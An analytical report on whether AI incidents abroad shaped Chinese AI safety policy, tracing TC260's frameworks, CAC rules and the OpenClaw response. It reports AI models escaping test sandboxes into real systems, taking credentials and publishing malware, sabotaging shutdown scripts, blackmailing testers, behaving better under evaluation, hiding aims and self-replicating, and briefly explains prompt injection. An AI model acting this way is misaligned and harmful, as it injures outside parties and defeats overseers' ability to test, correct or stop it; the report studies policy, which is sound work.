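# How AI incidents abroad affect attitudes to AI risk and policy in China

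## What counts as a foreign AI incident, and who in China can act on one?

In September 2026, China's main guidance on AI risk added a sentence about models that exploit flaws in a test environment to score better, and in doing so "break through isolation limits and intrude into real outside systems". The guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, the national technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards. It attributes the sentence to industry reports and names no company or country. Two months earlier, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human direction) from the American company OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

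Events abroad may have put the sentence there. But China also has its own developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), scientists who were warning of catastrophic risks well before 2026, and a regulator that has written rules for AI since 2022. Any of these could lead to a new rule without an accident abroad. To judge whether foreign events played a part, we need some idea of which events count, who in Beijing can respond to them, and what would show that a response came from the event.

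### Four kinds of incident

A foreign AI incident is a publicised failure, loss of control, attack or dangerous test result outside China. Many happen entirely in a laboratory, where a model misbehaves inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment for testing) and nobody outside is harmed. TC260's examples include a model that altered or disabled the script meant to shut it down, and models that deliberately lowered their performance when they detected that they were being evaluated. A foreign incident can also involve a Chinese model. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

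A real-world breach by an AI system is similar behaviour, but with a victim. Little separates the two, as the cases in Mint's *Experimental AI systems have been going on hacking sprees* show. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test logs and found that three of its Claude models had reached real systems. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access by mistake. One model took credentials and data from a company's database. Another published malicious software, which a security firm downloaded and ran. Only the most advanced of the three stopped when it concluded that its target was real. These cases count as breaches because the tests reached the computers of people who had not agreed to take part.

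When people use AI to carry out an attack, the model does what its user wants. TC260 treats this separately from breaches. It has one entry for the spread of attack skills to people who lack them, and another for agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. Misuse is a familiar subject in Chinese security circles. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on the misuse of AI by non-state groups, covers terrorists and transnational criminals. In April, Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in London warned in a joint statement that groups with little technical ability could command some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (summarised in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

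Incidents that harm users are less dramatic. For example, an agent might leak its owner's data, use permissions it should never have had, or follow a stranger's instructions, or a companion robot might make its user dependent on it. Regulators probably find these cases easiest to act on, because the same product, or a very similar one, may already have users in China.

A foreign company can also alarm Beijing without anything going wrong. In an article in September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, singled out two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, a Hong Kong summary of the article, reports that he saw them as marking a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and attack and defence run automatically, and that he saw a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure. If a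 foreign model can find holes in software that Chinese banks or power companies also run, the danger to them begins when the model exists, and Chinese officials may first learn of it when the developer publishes its test results. The disclosure of a dangerous capability therefore belongs with the laboratory results, even where the model behaved as its makers intended.

### Who can act, and with what power

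The Communist Party leadership sets the direction of AI policy. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior officials that sets the country's economic and social course, called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that months then passed without clear signs of a government-connected institution for this purpose. A statement from the leadership gives ministries permission and a reason to act, but officials below the leadership still have to write the rules. The same caution applies to Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes the speech as his first known mention of AI-specific loss of control, but expresses doubt that he meant what safety researchers mean by alignment, the problem of making a system pursue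 the goals its makers intended.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes many of the country's AI rules, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) ranks it as China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. CAC has issued binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. It also audits models and keeps a register of AI services, with which companies filed 238 generative services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Any restriction prompted by a foreign incident also has to get past the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, whose main concern is growth. The Commission signed the generative AI regulation directly after CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures is one measure of influence in China.

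Two bodies work under CAC. TC260, a standards committee, turns regulation into engineering requirements but cannot punish anyone. After 2023, for example, it told developers of generative AI in detail how to comply. It also issues short practice guides. The preface to its *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI applications, lists "hot topics and incidents" alongside laws and standards as subjects for the series. By TC260's own description, then, an incident is a valid reason to issue a new guide. The other body, the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT), issues warnings and coordinates the handling of attacks, and it can act within days, while a standard takes months or years.

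The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees software, telecoms and electronics firms. In May 2026 it issued a policy on AI agents with CAC and the economic planner. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the policy tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, can declare a foreign model a threat and pursue intruders, but it does not license AI products. The foreign ministry deals with other governments, but what its diplomats promise abroad does not bind Chinese companies until a domestic regulator acts. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent some of its most technical people, while Beijing sent a delegation centred on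 foreign affairs. The talks stalled.

### How outsiders reach the rule-makers

The best-documented case of outside influence is the generative AI regulation of 2023. CAC's first draft required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published amendments, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final text adopted many of the suggestions. Companies also help write standards. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and Ant Group helped draft TC260's January guide, alongside CNCERT, state banks and an MIIT institute. For Framework 3.0, the committee brought together 26 research institutes, universities and firms, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews.

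State-affiliated institutes produce the studies. For example, CAICT, a research academy close to MIIT, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on safety governance for companies that need a plan of action. Universities handle much of the contact with foreigners. The Tsinghua report on misuse grew out of meetings in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a mediation organisation. Some leading experts have also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). State media convey official views to the public and set the tone in which others discuss an event.

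How much experts influence policy is disputed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that many of the academic debates have had little effect on policy. The success of the scholars and Baidu in 2023 does not really contradict this, since they were asking for looser rules when a weak economy was already pushing the leadership that way. Experts who want tighter rules after a foreign incident have no such economic pressure in their favor. Experts also don't all want the same thing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control over very advanced AI as a risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

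### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for safety against accidents and security against adversaries. TC260's title page uses both senses in English, with "AI Safety" in the framework's title and "Cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that issued it. Translators have to choose between them, and a note from the law firm Haynes Boone, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, used "security" for the first edition of the same document. According to Singer and Sheehan, "AI safety" in China had largely meant control of content until late 2022.

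This ambiguity affects how people interpret an incident. An English-speaking engineer who reads that a model escaped its sandbox sees a safety failure. A Chinese official can treat the same news as a foreign cyber threat, which is also a matter of *anquan*, and respond with firewalls and domestic software instead of stricter tests for Chinese models. The documents use the term broadly enough to allow this. TC260 counts other countries' export controls on chips and software among the inherent *anquan* risks of AI, and Chen's six risks range from political rumours and leaked secrets to foreign technological monopoly. More talk of *anquan* after an incident is therefore weak evidence of more worry about loss of control, and one has to look at what a proposed measure would require people to do.

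### From comment to enforcement

Responses differ in how much they commit the state to. In rising order:

1. Commentary comes from editorial writers, scholars and social media users. After the Hugging Face attack, ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* found some calling it one more case of dangerous American AI and others asking how Chinese organisations should protect themselves. Even a state newspaper is a poor guide to what the government will do. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September that companies pace frontier development, China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", as Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* recalls. That month the paper also ran China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

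2. Official speech commits an office to a position. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answers questions about the American warnings with a call for safeguards against AI "getting out of control", and points to the framework released the day before.

3. Guidance tells companies what the authorities would like. The framework belongs here. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that it asks developers to validate safety during training, but gives no independent evaluator a legal right of access. It can still matter later, because, as Carnegie Endowment observes of the 2025 edition, it may preview standards and regulations.

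4. A binding rule creates a duty. The generative AI regulation covers training data and lets regulators inspect it, though only for companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. A mandatory national standard would bind too, and by September 2026 China had begun to draft one for agents. A general AI law remained a project: in mid-October an issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still covering drafts by experts.

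5. Enforcement means that somebody inspects, refuses or fines. Binding rules do not always get this far. The regulation on recommendation algorithms told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague to enforce. CAC's audits of language models have concentrated on answers to politically sensitive questions, and checking whether an agent can escape its sandbox would take other skills.

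### Four tests of influence

A change in Chinese policy can follow a foreign incident without resulting from it. Four tests help tell the two cases apart: whether the change came after the incident, whether its text describes the incident, whether officials cited the incident as a reason, and whether the change was already under way when the incident happened.

Timing can show that an incident did not cause a policy, but it is weak evidence that it did. TC260 has published its framework every September since 2024, and it released the latest edition at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Any large summer incident will therefore come before a new edition, whether or not it influenced the text.

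The wording is better evidence if it is specific. A general warning about loss of control could have been written in any year, but a description of a model that breaks isolation to improve its test score and ends up in a real outside system closely matches what OpenAI disclosed in July.

Officials' stated reasons are hard to interpret, even though they seem the most direct proof that a foreign incident led to a Chinese rule. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems. Wang came close to citing the July events, but warning of a danger is different from saying that it led to a rule. The official announcement of Framework 3.0 cites only new trends in AI and new challenges in governance as reasons. Officials also have motives both to exaggerate and to play down the role of an American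 accident. It is a convenient argument for a rule they already wanted, but they may not want to admit that events in the United States influenced Beijing.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the change was already under way. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters report in The Standard, traces the loss-of-control scenario to the framework's first edition in 2024 and the principle of preventing it to the second in 2025. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says AI safety rose on Beijing's agenda largely because the technology developed, and partly because groups within China pressed the issue on the leadership. Neither explanation requires a foreign accident. But drafters can add a paragraph in the last weeks to a document long in preparation, so the framework as a whole may have been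 under way already while its sentence about broken isolation was not.

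## What did China say about loss of control before 2026?

By the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, China's official guidance had warned for almost two years that AI could escape human control. Xi Jinping had called for an emergency response system for AI, and the national disaster plan already mentioned AI. These earlier steps alone could have led to further policy changes in 2026, so any claim about the effect of the incidents depends on what China's position was at the end of 2025.

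The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), is broad enough to cover both a faulty self-driving car and a superintelligent machine. According to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a study of terms by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, it has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. In ordinary use it means that something stops working according to its rules or to human wishes, or that people lose the ability to steer and manage it.

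### The rules that followed ChatGPT

The foreign event that most shaped Chinese AI policy before 2026 was probably OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Many in the Party had believed that China had matched or even overtaken the United States in important areas of AI, but ChatGPT showed otherwise, as Singer and Sheehan recount. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips a month earlier, and the Chinese economy grew by only 3.1 percent that year, so the leadership was ready to give up some control to help its companies catch up.

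CAC's 2023 regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures, came out of this period. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) summarise the main duties it imposes in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A company whose model can sway public opinion or mobilise people has to register it with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. The company has to show that the model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

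None of this concerns a model that deceives its developer or resists shutdown. The duties also depend on the model's influence on the public, not its capabilities. A company could train a far more dangerous model for its own use and have no duties under these rules until it offered the model as a service to the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the regulation would probably not have covered a Chinese company in the same position.

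Long-term dangers did come up in the technical work that followed. In February 2024, seven months before the first edition of the framework, TC260 told companies in a draft on generative AI security to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" and named self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. But the standard that TC260 issued in April 2025 covers 31 risks, which range from illegal content and discrimination to unreliable service. Zhang and colleagues propose adding tests for catastrophic risk to it, which suggests that the draft's warning did not become a requirement.

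Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in Chinese policy, with Beijing loosening regulation of technology companies when it thinks China is behind and tightening it when it thinks China is strong. ChatGPT, a shock from abroad, led to lighter rules than CAC had wanted, which fits this pattern. A foreign incident could also lead to lighter rules if officials see it mainly as a sign of how capable American models have become.

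### From self-replication to a sudden leap

TC260 published the first edition of its framework on 9 September 2024. Its warning about loss of control is a single sentence, listed last under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. The official English text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), warns of the risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, seeking power and attempting "to seize control from humans". The Reuters report in The Straits Times words the passage more cautiously, saying that such a development could not be ruled out.

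TC260 pairs every risk with a technical countermeasure in a table at the back. For loss of control, it calls for "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" for AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety and health. These measures would help a power company whose AI system went out of control, but would do little about a model that copied itself out of a developer's laboratory, because the list doesn't include laboratories.

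Other parts of the document come closer to what a frontier developer might need. TC260 recommended that developers test models in sandbox simulations, that the authorities register systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, and that an emergency mechanism be set up with plans and drills. It did not link any of these specifically to an AI seizing control. It also used "loss of control" in a much more ordinary sense, for systems in finance, energy or transport that fail because of improper use or an outside attack.

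TC260 published the second edition on 15 September 2025. It kept the scenario but added an earlier stage, in which AI's intelligence makes an abrupt "leap" that is bigger than anyone expected. Only after that would the AI gather resources, copy itself and try to gain power. A leap would leave regulators less time to notice the danger and respond. TC260 also added a principle for the whole framework, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

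The countermeasures became more specific too. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which begins with keeping humans in control at critical stages and giving them the final say. TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" so that operators could stop a system quickly in "extreme situations". It also introduced grades of AI risk, based on a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists five levels, the highest being "extremely serious". Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading into a formal standard.

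Chinese experts close to the process made strong claims about the second edition. Wang Yingchun of the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because the core aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. China Daily quotes this from a commentary on CAC's website. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the update had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". Another expert, also on CAC's site, referred to a possible "AI breaking loose" that would threaten human survival.

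CAC published such readings, which suggests it was at least comfortable with them. But the readings do not show how much priority loss of control had. The second edition covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer leave open how the Party ranks them. They write that control of politically sensitive content had driven the binding rules until then, and they did not expect this to change.

### What the leadership asked for in 2025

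In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the Party's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a probable danger that people neglect. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate confidently on a highway. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that top officials rarely use the term "gray rhino", and that in finance it has accompanied concrete government action. Ding was talking about a race between countries, which is a separate problem from what a model might do by itself.

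Two decisions in February brought AI into the state's disaster planning. The new National Emergency Response Plan, which replaced a 2005 version, listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial irregularities. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on public security that included AI alongside natural disasters and food and drug safety.

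In April Xi told another Politburo session that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges, and called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The government then promised a "rapid, effective response" in fields such as AI in a white paper on national security.

One item on a list in the emergency plan is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. TC260's September 2025 guide for companies that run generative AI services is better evidence of what officials meant by an AI emergency.

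Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarizes this guide. The guide covers three kinds of incident: harmful or illegal content, leaks and manipulation of data, and cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model. TC260 sorts them into four levels by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. An example of the highest level is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Under the guide, companies should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, suspend a service if necessary and report significant incidents to the regulator.

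Loss of control does not appear in TC260's guide. An AI company that followed the guide would know whom to call if its chatbot spread rumours, and might use the same channel if an agent escaped, but TC260 had not planned for the second case. TC260 had released a draft in December 2024, so Xi's call in April 2025 gave more authority to work already under way.

The law changed even less. In October 2025 the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it took effect in 2017, and added Article 20, on AI. Under this article the state supports AI research, improves ethical guidelines and strengthens the monitoring and assessment of risks. The article is in a chapter on what the state promotes, and according to Concordia AI it places no new obligations on developers.

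A general AI law might have created one. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced such a law in 2023, but by March 2025 the legislature's leadership was promising only more research. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued for a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems. He cited leading AI scientists' warnings about a superintelligence that threatens human survival. He also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed a general AI law at all (Concordia AI covers his essay).

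### Warnings without an accident

Some prominent Chinese researchers warned about loss of control before any model had escaped. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Science* in May 2024, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. Three of the signatories worked at Tsinghua University: the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao, the AI researcher Zhang Yaqin and the policy scholar Xue Lan. The university published a Chinese translation.

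In September 2024, the same month as the first framework, Yao and Xue joined foreign scientists in another statement, from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice. They asked governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Less than a year later, Xi asked for something similar. He may have taken the idea from the scientists, but China has had a national system for emergencies since the early 2000s, and officials could have extended it to AI without outside advice.

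The dialogues' influence is easier to trace among the experts who explained the framework to a Chinese audience. In a journal under a government cybersecurity body, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and quoted both Hinton and the Venice statement. The dialogues' warnings had therefore reached a readership of officials within months. But these experts were interpreting a finished text that already included the sentence on self-replication, so their commentary doesn't show that the dialogues led to that sentence.

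Chinese experts also worked on the subject through official channels. Thirty governments nominated members to the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science led by Bengio, and China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge later led a report for the World Internet Conference, which CAC organises. Their November 2025 report called for international protocols for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI concludes that experts were still ahead of the political leadership in driving the subject there.

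Because no AI system had yet caused a disaster like Chernobyl, some Chinese writers drew on accidents in other technologies. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, an article on safety limits for AI, used a hypothetical "Chernobyl accident" in AI to argue for planning around the worst case. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, where the Party trains its officials.

### The laboratory results of 2025

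In 2025, researchers in the United States and China published test results, which were more concrete than warnings. CAICT, the research academy close to MIIT, summarised them in its January 2026 report.

The first came from Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It instructed OpenAI's models to allow a shutdown and then tried to switch them off with a script. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 did not allow the shutdown. Two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and Codex-mini, also sometimes bypassed or sabotaged the script.

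Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faced a staged scenario in which testers were about to shut it down. In 84 percent of runs, it tried to blackmail them into stopping. This rate is not directly comparable with o3's, because Palisade measured disobedience to a plain instruction, while the blackmail scenario put the model under threat. Neither figure measures how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

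The third result came from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, who found that reasoning models with between 32 and 671 billion parameters, and agents with a memory, behaved more safely under evaluation than in real settings. China's system relies on an assessment before release, which is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. Hiding an ability by underperforming on purpose is a different behaviour, but it creates much the same problem for the regulator. CAICT adds that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes concealed their aims in extreme scenarios and tried to evade the evaluation.

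CAICT took these results seriously and without much scrutiny. Its source for the blackmail figure is Campus Technology, an American trade magazine, and it mentions none of the limits of the experiments. It also did not use them against the United States. It presented them as properties of frontier models in general, and recommended methods from foreign laboratories to deal with them:

- Anthropic and several partners had proposed test environments that mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use, so that it cannot adjust its behaviour.
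- Apollo Research, a British organisation, had proposed traps that look like routine tasks and bring out hidden abilities.
- OpenAI had worked on monitoring a model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

Other Chinese researchers found dangerous behaviour. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. In a March 2025 study with Tsinghua researchers, twelve models made decisions in 14,400 simulated crises. Many chose harmful actions without malicious instructions and then tried to cover them up, and the models with stronger reasoning were often worse. Results like these could have worried officials in Beijing even without the American findings.

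None of the changes in Framework 2.0 that The Straits Times, SESEC, and Sheehan and Singer single out concerns a model that resists shutdown or cheats in a test. The results could still have influenced the framework, since the press had reported the blackmail figure by early June 2025, more than three months before the release. Sheehan and Singer connect the revision with the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, gives the more general official explanation that the technology is evolving rapidly and its risks are growing.

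The second edition's remedy, one-click control, also suggests that it did not take the 2025 findings into account. One-click control works only if the system lets people use it, which Palisade's experiment had put in doubt. TC260 described the sabotaged shutdown script and the deliberate underperformance a year later, in Framework 3.0, so the findings probably came too late for the second edition.

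### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a report of 24 November 2025, separate from the one that followed in January. It proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind it. Risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems come first. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries rank as medium because they are common but do limited damage. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental work, ranks lower because CAICT judged that its low near-term likelihood and immature technology outweighed its very high severity. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

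CAICT's own testing reflected the same order of priorities. It released an assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI alongside the report. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and CAICT rated two of the models as high risk. CAICT also observed that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions in models, while Chinese ones check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values (Concordia AI summarises both documents).

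This ranking was the view of one institute under the industry ministry, and people around CAC used stronger language. But it is the only explicit one by a Chinese state body from this period, and it fits what the state had done by then. The state had issued binding rules and an emergency procedure for misinformation and data leaks, but had addressed loss of control only through a principle and a paragraph in a non-binding framework.

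CAICT accepted that an AI beyond human control would do enormous damage but doubted that this would happen soon, and the laboratory results did not settle the matter. Its January 2026 report, which gave the shutdown and blackmail figures, described global attention as shifting from large, general risks to the safety problems that companies meet in practice. An escape with a real victim would be harder to set aside and might change the ranking, because it would be direct evidence of how likely loss of control is.

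## Do incidents abroad matter more when similar products are used in China?

In November 2025, CAICT ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority. That same month, Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people can run on their own computers. By March 2026, sixty-year-olds were queueing in Shanghai for help installing it.

Any flaw that researchers abroad found in OpenClaw also affected computers running it in China. The parallel is looser for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, relative or lover, because Chinese companies sell services that are similar to the American ones but not the same. In the United States, families have sued over the suicides of teenagers who confided in chatbots.

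### OpenClaw in China

OpenClaw is an agent that connects a language model to the user's files and accounts. The user messages it through an app such as WhatsApp, and it clears an inbox, books a table or checks in for a flight. To do this, it needs access to local files and permission to call outside services and install extensions.

The early trouble abroad was fairly minor. One user reported that OpenClaw "went rogue" and sent hundreds of messages after gaining access to iMessage, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Security experts worried more about the agent's design, which lets it see private data, read content written by strangers, and send information out. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the agent may follow it and reveal the user's passwords.

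Chinese companies spread OpenClaw quickly. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax offered their own versions with one-click installation. The Indian Express' *China warns state agencies, banks against installing apps running OpenClaw* describes installation drives in Shanghai, with Tencent among the companies behind them. MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 640 percent in the two months after its listing. Local governments also promoted OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications.

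MIIT issued the first official warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February, flagging "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* traces the sequence). On the evening of 10 March, CNCERT, the emergency response team, issued a broader alert that called the default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that an attacker who got in could easily take over the whole system. It advised users to tighten network controls, check where plugins came from and install updates promptly (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*).

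Around the same time, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. Some notices banned staff from installing it on office computers, and on personal phones that used the office network. Others only required prior approval, and several told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. All this comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, and neither MIIT nor the agency that supervises state-owned enterprises immediately replied to Bloomberg's questions. The word "ban" in the Tom's Hardware headline is too strong for the notices as a whole.

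MIIT also worked with agent providers and security firms to write instructions for ordinary users, which it published through its database. It told users to run only the latest official version, grant as few permissions as possible and keep the logs switched on. It warned in particular about connecting the agent to messaging apps, which could give it excessive power to read, change and delete files. About a week after CNCERT's alert, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the Chinese nickname for the program, which has a lobster logo. TC260 then drafted a practice guide covering the program from installation to removal.

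These agencies were mostly worried about attackers and leaks. CNCERT also warned that OpenClaw might misread what its user wanted, which is a safety problem in the narrow sense, but the state security manual dealt with the program's potential to spread misinformation. Ordinary security risks were enough to justify keeping it off a bank's computers, without any theory of runaway AI.

Domestic use probably explains the timing of the wider response better than any particular failure abroad. MIIT had known about risky versions since early February, but the wider response came almost five weeks later, after installing the program had become a craze. In its alert, CNCERT mentioned the surge in downloads and the one-click services on the major Chinese cloud platforms. More vulnerabilities had also become public by then, so the growth in use was not the only reason. Still, the same flaws would hardly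 have led to notices at the largest banks if few people in China had used the program.

### What the May opinions require

On 8 May 2026 CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. Three of its provisions bear on loss of control:

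- Item 8 lists "loss of operational control" among the risks that research on agent security should guard against, next to data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities.
- Item 2 calls for tools that detect abnormal behaviour and improve the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from "non-compliant agent behavior".
- Item 6 sorts decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those that the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them.

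Loss of control here means an agent doing something its user did not allow. In an accompanying interview, translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official listed 行为失控 (loss of control over behaviour) alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised operations. This meaning is much closer to the iMessage episode than to the self-replicating AI in TC260's framework. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts find the more extreme American scenarios unrealistic because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down.

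Item 2 of the opinions lists detecting and blocking improper behaviour as a capability that China should develop, without making any particular company responsible for it or setting a deadline. It is in a chapter on technical foundations for the industry, under a heading about the agent toolchain. The opinions have often been read as stricter than they are. Outlook India, in an account based on Reuters, writes that the rules "require developers" to get better at detecting and blocking such behaviour.

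The rest of the text is similar. The document has no effective date or penalties, and many of its sentences tell unnamed parties to explore, strengthen or encourage something. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines", which is roughly accurate. Item 11, which comes closest to a duty, tells CAC and other regulators to follow existing laws, regulations and security standards when they decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors and apply registration, testing and product recalls there. A company's duty would therefore have to come from one of those existing rules. Everyday entertainment and office agents, which cover most uses of OpenClaw, are subject to self-assessment and industry self-regulation.

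The opinions are therefore guidance, unlike the companion chatbot rules, which CAC and four other bodies had issued a month earlier and which became enforceable on 15 July 2026. The two are easy to confuse because both deal with emotional dependence among minors and the elderly.

Guidance can still affect behaviour, especially in the state sector. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, reads the opinions as ground rules for governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the big platforms when they test and roll out agents. He expects narrower legislation on typical risks to follow (summarised in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*).

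The user's final say will be hard to put into practice, with or without a penalty. An agent can send hundreds of messages in a few minutes, before the user can object. Unless the product asks for permission first, the user can only complain afterwards, but a product that asks every time is less useful as an agent.

### Did OpenClaw lead to the opinions?

CAC did not attribute the opinions to OpenClaw when it explained them. In May, a CAC official answering questions mentioned phone assistants, device managers and cloud-based agents, and cited Xi's Politburo speech of April 2025. The official presented the opinions as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. A government with that target needs a policy on agents even without incidents such as an agent flooding a user's contacts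 with messages.

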